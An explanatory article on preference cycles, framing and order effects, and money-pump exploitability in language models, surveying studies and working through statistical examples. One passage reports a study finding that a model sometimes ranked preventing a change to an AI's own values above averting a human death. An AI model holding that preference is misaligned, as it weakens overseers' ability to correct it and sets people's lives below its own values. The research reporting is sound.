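# Preference cycles in language models and whether they can be exploited

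## Preferences, cycles and money pumps

A preference cycle occurs when a person or model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied cycles in human choices for decades, and computer scientists now look for them in large language models. Researchers usually show a model many pairs of options, ask it to choose one from each pair, and check whether a single ranking could have produced all its answers.

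Interest in preference cycles in language models is partly practical, because companies and households have begun to let the models make decisions about money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, lending and household saving among the uses. In theory, an agent whose preferences form a cycle will accept a series of trades, called a money pump, that returns it to its starting point with less money. Researchers know far more about whether language models' choices cycle than about whether a money pump would work on them.

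### Preferences, rankings and utility

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between two options. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she says that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. The answers record which option, if either, she prefers in each pair, but not by how much.

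Two conditions turn such answers into a ranking. Completeness requires an answer for every pair, and "equally desirable" counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose preferences are incomplete because they cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A cycle breaks transitivity with a strict preference at every step. In a milder failure, a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference one grain of sugar makes may rate each cup in a long series equal to the next, yet still prefer the first cup, with no sugar, to the last, with 999 grains.

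Most experiments on language models rule out the milder kind because they use a forced choice, in which a prompt shows two options and the model must name one. Three options form three pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

A utility function u gives each option a number so that the preferred option of any pair has the higher number and equally good options have the same number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. These conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. A cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

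Osborne and Rubinstein prove the other half by assigning numbers in stages. They give the worst option in the set, or all of the worst options if several tie, the number 1. They then remove what they have numbered, give the worst of what remains the number 2, and continue until nothing remains. There is always a worst option because a path that starts anywhere and keeps moving to something strictly worse has to stop. Transitivity prevents the path from returning to an option it has already passed, and the set is finite. Completeness then guarantees that every other option is at least as good as the one where the path stopped. If the set consists of a single cycle, the path never stops and the construction fails at its first stage.

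The numbers show only the order of the options. If 5, −1 and −17 represent someone's ranking of three options, then 3, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. To measure strength of preference, theorists add lotteries to the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveler who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Researchers use "coherence" to mean how well a set of choices fits a single ranking or utility function.

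People are often incoherent in this sense. Osborne and Rubinstein asked their readers 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 respondents, only 15% never violated transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples. One triple consisted of three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with the hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost all respondents called those two equally good, yet a quarter violated transitivity on the triple, because they compared the third package differently with each version. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by wording, order or labels that leave the options the same.

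Combining consistent rankings can also produce a cycle. Suppose a chooser compares three options two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the first criterion ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two criteria. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century for majority voting. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that something similar happens inside language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values.

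### A money pump with numbers

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds C, has some cash, and will pay at least one dollar to trade any option for one it prefers. A trader who knows this makes three offers.

| Offer the agent accepts | What it holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | C | 0 dollars |
| Give up C and 1 dollar for B | B | 1 dollar |
| Give up B and 1 dollar for A | A | 2 dollars |
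| Give up A and 1 dollar for C | C | 3 dollars |

Each swap is an improvement by the agent's own preferences, but the agent ends up with the item it started with and three dollars less. The trader can then repeat the offers. After a hundred rounds, the agent has paid 300 dollars and still holds C.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the earliest example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited Norman Dalkey. A professor has a contract for a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, and the dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. Between neighboring ranks, the professor prefers the more prestigious job because the difference in pay is small. Between the top and bottom ranks, the professor prefers the higher salary. In Gustafsson's retelling, the dean takes a 20-dollar bribe for each change of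 contract, and after three changes the professor has the original contract back and is 60 dollars poorer. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in a 1965 paper.

Philosophers use the money pump story to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Critics dispute some of the argument's assumptions, including that the agent will pay for each swap whatever it has already paid, and that it does not look ahead to later offers. A related trick, the Dutch book, is a set of bets at an agent's own stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens. In both cases, the quantity of practical interest is exploitability, which is how much another party can take from an agent by making offers it accepts.

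### What a language model does when asked to choose

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats.

Buchanan and Foster used this machinery to study choices directly. A typical prompt of theirs describes two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the other with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, and asks for the letter of the preferred one. The model's choice is then a single token. If s is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

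P = e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens in the vocabulary).

Temperature controls how random the model's choice is. Suppose the score for the first letter is one point higher than the score for the second, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then picks the first letter 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2, and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the first letter almost always. Buchanan and Foster prove that this sampling rule is exactly a random utility model, a standard model in economics that adds random noise to each option's score and chooses the option with the highest total.

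The sampling rule does not guarantee that the model has a stable utility function, because each pair of options is a new prompt for which the model computes new scores. A portfolio may score differently beside a cautious alternative than beside a risky one, so cycles are possible even at zero temperature. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat transitivity as something to test.

If a preference is just a choice, and the chooser must choose, then completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But a language model can always produce some other token, such as the start of a refusal. Buchanan and Foster therefore measure completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. Chawla and colleagues report that models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

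Repeated runs can differ for reasons other than the draw. Identical inputs may give different outputs even at a temperature of zero, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) attributes part of this to the system that serves the model, for instance how it batches requests and rounds numbers. The paper also describes how one sampled token can change everything after it. This matters most in a reasoning mode, where a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, because the final letter then depends on hundreds of earlier draws. Experimenters cannot always fix these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that developers must leave the temperature parameter out of their requests and cannot switch the thinking off, so researchers cannot repeat the one-token experiment on those models in its original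 form.

Memory is the other large difference from a human subject. A model works from its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's developer interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with each request. A model that picked A over B in one session has no record of that choice when a new session offers B and C, unless a program stores the earlier answer and adds it to the new prompt. Many agents include such a program, and Hydari and Iqbal count stored memory as part of an agent's state, along with the conversation and the available tools.

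"The model prefers A to B" is therefore shorthand for saying that the model picks A more often than B under a particular prompt. Researchers estimate how often by asking many times. Chawla and colleagues state that by "preference" they mean only that the behavior looks as if an ordering had produced it. Most philosophers use the word for a judgment that explains a person's choices, but the experiments on language models do not need that stronger sense. A user typically sees only one answer, so if a model picks A in 60% of trials, about four users in ten get B.

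### Cycles, presentation and profit

Three questions about a language model's choices have different answers: whether the choices form cycles, whether they change with how the options are presented, and whether anyone can profit from either.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on portfolio menus and found that their preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. However, moving an option to a different position on the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, because a change in strength reverses a choice only when the two options are nearly tied. A model can therefore be sensitive to presentation and still have few or no cycles.

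Chawla and colleagues found the reverse combination. They asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. In nearly every case, the models were more inconsistent than random noise around a single ranking could explain, and significant inconsistency remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The test checks for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles, but some of the inconsistencies were clearly cyclic. In dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

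The test material may explain part of the disagreement. It is easy to apply a simple rule to a portfolio described by two numbers, and Osborne and Rubinstein observe that people who follow a simple rule, such as attending only to price, find it easier to be consistent. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Chawla and colleagues also found violations in comparisons of city populations, which depend on a single number.

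Both strands of work reason about profit mostly from theory. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could extract wealth from someone if that person's model makes cyclic choices, but their own models hardly cycled. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) had a model choose between pairs of options, each offering units of a different resource, and searched the answers for cycles because they make money pumps very simple to construct. It then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a cycle, but none of these steps involved a trade.

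A trader can also profit without a preference cycle. If an agent always takes the option listed first, even when it costs a dollar, a trader can list B first when the agent holds A, then list A first once it holds B. The trader collects two dollars and the agent ends up with what it started with. This pump depends only on the order in which the options are listed. Memory also matters, because a model offered each trade in a new session has no record of what it has already paid unless its software keeps one.

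## How a model's preferences are elicited, and how wording and order change them

Most studies of language models' preferences rely on forced choices. Researchers write each option as a short sentence and label the two options in a pair A and B. They ask about each pair in both orders, several times each, and turn the counts into scores. Using both orders is important because some models choose partly by position.

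### From sentences to win rates

The options can be anything that fits in a sentence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used 50 outcomes, including receiving $10,000, averting one death in a particular region, saving 100 elephants, and an AI system gaining 100 AI chips. The paper compared outcomes in pairs because models struggle to apply a rating scale consistently.

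They modeled their design on *Utility Engineering* (2025), a large study by Mazeika and colleagues. Its prompt introduces two options as observations about the state of the world, then gives the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", the options labeled A and B, and an instruction to respond with only one of those letters.

Because answers vary from run to run, researchers ask about each pair many times in each order. Fifty outcomes form 1,225 pairs. Trhlik and colleagues asked about each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 24,500 answers from one model under one version of the prompt. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes, so 500 outcomes would form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used about 500 outcomes and asked fewer questions by concentrating on the most informative pairs.

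An option's win rate is the share of trials in which the model picks it over the other option. If a model picks x over y in 7 of 10 trials with x listed first, and in 5 of 10 with x listed second, the pooled win rate of x is 12 in 20, or 60%.

### Fitting scores to the win rates

A win rate describes one pair. To put all the options on one scale, researchers fit a random utility model to all the win rates at once. One such model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the win rate as

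P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores. This is the rule by which a language model draws one of two letters at a temperature of 1, so a gap of 1 again gives 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The Thurstone model gives each option its own bell-shaped noise:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here μ is an option's average score, σ is the spread of its noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If one option's average score is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts it will be chosen 76% of the time when both spreads are 1, and 64% when both are 2. The Thurstone model can therefore represent unusually erratic choices involving a particular outcome. In both models, adding the same number to every score changes no predictions, because only the gaps between scores matter. Trhlik and colleagues,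 who used the Thurstone model, fixed the scale by giving the outcome "no change" a score of zero.

Suppose a language model compares three options, with 20 trials per pair. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 16 times. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores that make these counts most probable, which are the scores at which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 31 of its 40 trials, B won 20 and C won 9. With B's score set to zero, the scores that reproduce these totals are 0.86 for A and −0.86 for C.

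| Pair | Observed wins in 20 | Fitted wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 14 |
| B over C | 15 | 14 |
| A over C | 16 | 17 |

A Thurstone fit with equal spreads gives the same fitted wins after rounding.

A cycle would show up only as a mismatch between the observed wins and the wins the fitted model predicts. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 15 of 20 trials. Every option then wins 20 of its 40 trials, so the three scores are equal and the fitted model predicts 10 wins in 20 for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the language model was indifferent among the three. A separate statistical test is needed to tell whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

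A common check is how well the scores predict choices left out of the fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this check for seven models and four kinds of options: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits. Widespread cycles as strong as the one above would have lowered those figures sharply, but cycles among options with nearly equal scores could still account for some of the errors.

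### Sampled answers and token scores

Researchers can skip repeated sampling if they can see a model's token scores, called logits. One pass through the network gives the scores of "A" and "B", and the difference between them determines the odds of one answer against the other. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from seven open-weight models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces did not provide them, so the researchers sampled each menu 20 to 50 times for those companies' models.

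Sampling is less precise. If the true win rate is 50%, a count from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so 8 wins and 12 wins are both common. Sampling also cannot reliably distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. The model chooses the higher-scoring letter 99.3% of the time when the gap between the token scores is 5, and 99.995% of the time when it is 10, so 20 trials will usually produce 20 wins in either case.

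Researchers who use token scores have to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that represent the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster counted seven tokens for "A" in Meta's Llama 3.1. The method also suits only single-token answers, and if the model reasons first, the scores reflect only that one line of reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of the forced-choice prompt. One asks for the letter alone, and the other lets the model reason first and end with a marked answer, from which the researchers take the letter.

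### How order can hide a preference or imitate a cycle

A framing effect and a preference cycle are different failures, but a careless experimental design can make one look like the other. Suppose a model's scores for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 1. The bonus is larger than any gap between the scores, so at a temperature near zero the model always picks the first option listed.

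If researchers list each pair in alphabetical order, the model picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, which fits the ranking A, B, C. If they list each pair in reverse alphabetical order, its answers fit the ranking C, B, A. The answers are consistent within each order. But if the researchers list A before B, B before C, and C before A, the model picks the first option each time and its answers form a cycle. The listing order produces this cycle, even though the underlying scores contain none.

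Asking in both orders and pooling the answers removes the false cycle, but it can hide what the model is doing. The table shows four imaginary models, each answering ten times in each order.

| Model | Picks A, with A listed first | Picks A, with B listed first | Pooled win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Indifferent, no position bias | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
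| Slightly prefers A, strong position bias | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60% |
| Slightly prefers A, no position bias | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A model that always picks the first option has the same pooled win rate as an indifferent one. The difference matters because whoever orders the options controls what the always-first model chooses, as in the pump that depends on listing order. Reporting results for the two orders separately distinguishes these models without any extra queries.

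Token scores separate a model's preference from the effect of order more cleanly than sampled answers do. Buchanan and Foster subtract the score of the letter B from the score of the letter A, once with the portfolios in their original order and once with them swapped. If the result is 1.5 when portfolio X is option A and 0.5 when portfolio Y is option A, half the difference (0.5) measures the preference for X, and half the sum (1.0) measures the advantage of being listed first. When a model picks the first option in every trial, counts of its sampled answers cannot show a preference between the portfolios, even if it has one.

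Order effects are common. Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. The models named the same country in both orders in only about 80% of trials.

### Six tests on portfolio menus

Buchanan and Foster's study tests the same twelve models for transitivity and for the effects of order and added options. The models include small open-weight ones from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, and commercial ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers built their menus from 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, and ran each prompt in a separate session.

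Each of the six tests checks a property that choices must have for one utility function to explain them, and each has a top score of 1. The first, completeness, is the probability that the model gives a valid answer. Monotonicity requires the model to prefer a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Continuity requires a model that ranks a above b and b above c to be indifferent between b and some portfolio on the path from c to a. All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity.

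To test transitivity, the researchers took three portfolios and looked at cases where the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c. The model passed if it also chose a over c. A model that chose at random would pass half the time.

Reflexivity measures whether the model treats identical options identically. The researchers offered the same portfolio as both A and B and compared the model's probabilities of answering with each letter. The score is 1 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if the model always gives the same letter.

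The sixth test, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding a third option not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Someone who is twice as likely to choose X as Y should still be twice as likely to do so after an inferior option Z is added. In this test, the added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the originals. The table gives the results for the four tests on which models differed.

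| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
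| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, produced a cycle in about one in seven scored triples. Its win rates came from 25 samples per menu, so some of those cycles may be sampling noise.

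Two features of the design favor high transitivity scores. In a third of the comparisons within the triples, one portfolio was better on both return and risk, which made the choice easy. The researchers also averaged out the effect of position before they scored the triples, so a user who tries only one ordering of the options may get less transitive answers.

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, so they nearly always gave the same letter when the portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm in itself, because either letter leads to the same portfolio. But position also decided some choices between different portfolios, and did so more often when the options were closer in value. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers counted how often a model picked the same slot in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where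 one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and in 42% of comparisons between portfolios of equal fitted utility.

The position effect seems to come from where an option appears rather than the letter that labels it. When the researchers replaced the labels A and B with randomly selected tokens, the results did not change meaningfully.

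### What a useless third option changes

No model came close to a perfect score of 1 on independence. Each score is 2 ÷ (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds after the inferior portfolio is added to the menu. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, and Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to about a fifteenfold change.

Even a change of that size reverses only close choices. If the odds in favor of X are 1,000 to 1, a fifteenfold drop leaves them at 67 to 1. If they are 3 to 1, the same drop makes Y the favorite.

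Strong preferences also lower the score. Gemma 4's token scores respond about forty times as strongly to a difference in utility as those of the smaller Llama 3.1, so a proportionally similar fluctuation changes its odds far more. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned copies of one model toward a chosen risk attitude, and the score for independence fell from 0.948 to 0.496 when they made the token scores four times as responsive to utility. The smaller Llama's 0.920 may therefore be partly due to its weak preferences.

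In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay found a similar pattern outside finance. Four small open models recommended films using a standard set of movie ratings. They violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases, independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59%, and contraction consistency in 37–65%. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a large set still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. In both studies, models violated transitivity far less often than independence, so a test that uses only pairs of options will miss most of the inconsistency.

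### The same menu in other words

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their results depended on the prompt's phrasing. They gave the open-weight models the same menus in three forms: the original sentences, a compact table, and a version with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Most models remained highly transitive, but their scores changed. Ministral 3 fell from 0.994 to 0.893 with the compact table, and Gemma 2 fell from 0.986 to 0.890 with the synonyms.

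Wording had a larger effect on what the models preferred. The researchers summarized each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in percentage points, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β is the penalty for risk. A positive β means that the model is risk averse, and all twelve models had one. In the original wording, the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011.

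Ministral 3 had the highest β, at 0.0114, but only 0.0043 with the compact table. Suppose one portfolio has a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation (R = 1,000), and a safer one has a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation (R = 136). The fitted model chooses the riskier portfolio 36% of the time with the original sentences and 51% of the time with the compact table. The smaller Llama 3.1's β fell about sixtyfold between the same two prompts, but its preferences were so weak that its choices on such a pair would hardly change.

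These are framing effects in the strict sense, since every number in the menu stayed the same.

### Whether reasoning removes the sensitivity

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the model chose between an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars and a certain 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, changed gains to losses, and asked for a bare answer, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. They also presented some gambles as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Each model answered 324 versions of the questions ten times each. The researchers gave the same gambles to 360 people.

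They measured order consistency as 1 minus the average gap between a gamble's win rates in the two orders. A model that always takes the first option scores 0, and a model whose win rates do not depend on order scores 1.

Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were barely affected by order and changed little between gains and losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly affected by both. The human participants were closer to the reasoning models in both respects. The difference between the two kinds of model remained when the opening words of the prompt were changed.

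Replacing "win" with "lose" changes the options themselves, not just the wording. Ge and colleagues score a model as consistent if its choice reverses when gains become losses. That is right for an agent that cares only about average payoffs, because an 80% chance of winning 5,000 is better on average than a certain gain of 3,500, and an 80% chance of losing 5,000 is worse on average than a certain loss of 3,500. But a cautious person with a coherent utility function could reasonably take the certain amount both times, and would score 0 on the pair. The order results are therefore better evidence of incoherence in the conversational models than the gain and loss results.

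Training seems to explain part of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that the versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved more like an agent that maximizes its average payoff. A simple explanation is that a model can calculate the average payoff of each gamble in the study, and a model that does so gets the same answer in either order, even when the averages are as close as $33 and $32.64. The experiment cannot show whether the same models would be as consistent in choices with nothing to calculate.

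Merely asking a model to reason does not have the same effect. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, their position bias grew in all four cases. The models' sensitivity to the portfolios themselves also changed, so the bias should be measured relative to that sensitivity. In units of the fitted utility function, each worth roughly one percentage point of expected return, the bias toward the first option rose from 4.5 to 14.4 in the smaller Llama 3.1, from 2.9 to 8.2 in Gemma 2, and from 3.9 to 6.4 in Ministral 3. Qwen 3 (8B) went from favoring the first option by 1.0 to favoring the second by 1.9.

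The two studies are compatible if the steadiness comes from training and not from writing out an explanation. Ge and colleagues' results on explanations also suggest this. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of the models closer to maximizing their average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back, especially the conversational models. The researchers suggest that such prompts may only make conversational models wordier.

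### Recasting the whole task

Other experiments change the story around the choice while keeping the payoffs the same. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight models in a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half.

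The models' offers depended heavily on whether the prompt told them to advise Player A or to play as Player A. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% of the pot as an adviser but offered about 51% as the player. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% to about 45%. The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers.

The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells it at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as before, with the discount in place of the share. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero, and other models also moved toward keeping the money. Cook and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the disguise works partly because it draws the models away from the academic literature on such games, which they otherwise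 recognize and cite.

Whether this is a framing effect depends on how the options are defined. If only the payoffs matter, the two versions are identical and the choices are inconsistent. If it matters who receives the money, a gift to another player differs from a discount for an institution, and a fair-minded person might treat them differently too. The advisor's role raises a similar problem, since advising someone how to keep their money is different from dividing money oneself. These results are good evidence that a prompt can steer a model's choices, but weaker evidence that the model contradicts itself.

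### Are the measured preferences artifacts of the format?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that forced choices can create the preferences they seem to measure. It responds to the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models value human lives differently depending on the country. A forced choice gives the model no way to answer that the lives are equally valuable. The study compared every possible pair of countries in both directions, with and without a neutral option. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries. The paper presents this result as a limitation of extracting preferences this way.

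A forced-choice prompt makes a model pick one of two countries even if it has no preference between them. If a slight association leads it to pick one country 55% of the time, the fitting procedure turns that into a difference in score. Enough of these small differences produce a complete ranking, even though the model might have called every pair equal if the prompt had allowed it.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in specific situations, and tested how the permitted answers affected the match. The two matched much better when models could be neutral or abstain in stating their values, because the researchers could then leave out weak preferences. When models could also abstain in the specific situations, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Many forced choices therefore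 come from models that would have declined if allowed. This suggests letting models decline and keeping only the preferences they volunteer.

Several findings count against the stronger claim that elicited preferences are only artifacts. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the preferences fitted by Mazeika and colleagues stayed coherent when the prompts were translated into seven languages, when capitalization, phrasing and option labels changed, and when unrelated text was added. The held-out predictions in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* show that the answers are far from random. Neither finding fully answers the critics, because all of these checks keep the forced choice, and even a slight association can produce perfectly regular answers. The same paper also found that the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives for the same models.

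Trhlik and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how far the preferences extend beyond one prompt. They asked five models the same question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

The task mattered much more than the wording of the question. The researchers tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries differed significantly when they changed the temperature, paraphrased the prompt or changed the task. Changing the temperature produced significant differences in 5% of tests, about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Paraphrasing did so in 10% of tests, and changing the task in 37%.

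The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes nevertheless stayed similar across tasks. The correlation between the rankings from any two tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A model that put preventing nuclear war far above receiving a dollar did so in every task. The changes came among outcomes of similar value, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked stopping a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region. It did so for six of seven regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three versions.

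Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's score to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied much more, but those results are less reliable because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

The artifact argument is therefore strongest for fine distinctions and exact exchange rates, and weakest for the broad ranking of very different outcomes. In the portfolio experiments, position effects likewise decided many of the close choices but vanished when one option was plainly better.

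A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose, in which case its answer describes the imagined writer. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this effect from a change in the model's own preferences. They argue that asking the bare question does not solve the problem, because it also produces a particular style, a formal one like that of a school essay. In their results, the bare question was often an outlier among the five versions.

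## Telling a real cycle from noise

A language model that chooses partly at random will sometimes produce a cycle even when its answers all come from a single ranking. To tell whether a cycle is real, researchers have to work out how many cycles chance alone would produce, which depends on how decisively the model chooses.

### How often chance produces a cycle

If a model flips a fair coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are cycles, so the model cycles 25% of the time. With many options, 25% is also close to the highest rate possible for any set of answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that Kendall and Smith devised to check human judges. For 50 options, which form 19,600 triples, the formula gives a maximum of 5,200 cycles, or 27%.

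Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, and follows the Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between the scores. If it picks the higher-ranked of two neighbors 60% of the time, it picks A over C 69% of the time. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, or about 11%. The opposite cycle has a probability of 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69, also about 11%, so the chance of getting either cycle is about 22%.

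| Win rate between neighbors | Win rate of A over C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

The ranking is the same in the last four rows, but the cycle rate falls from 22% to 0.5%. A cycle rate therefore measures how decisive a chooser is as well as how consistent it is. If the 60% chooser is a language model at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.25 cuts its cycle rate to about 5% and leaves its ranking unchanged.

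*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on comparisons of summaries, search results and events in stories. Models that gave the same answer more often when a question was repeated also produced fewer cycles.

Asking each question many times helps to tell a real cycle from noise. The table compares single answers with the majority answer out of 21 for three imaginary choosers.

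| Chooser | Cycles in single answers | Cycles in majorities of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, neighbors chosen at 60% | 22% | 5% |
| Real cycle, each step chosen at 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Coin flip on every pair | 25% | 25% |

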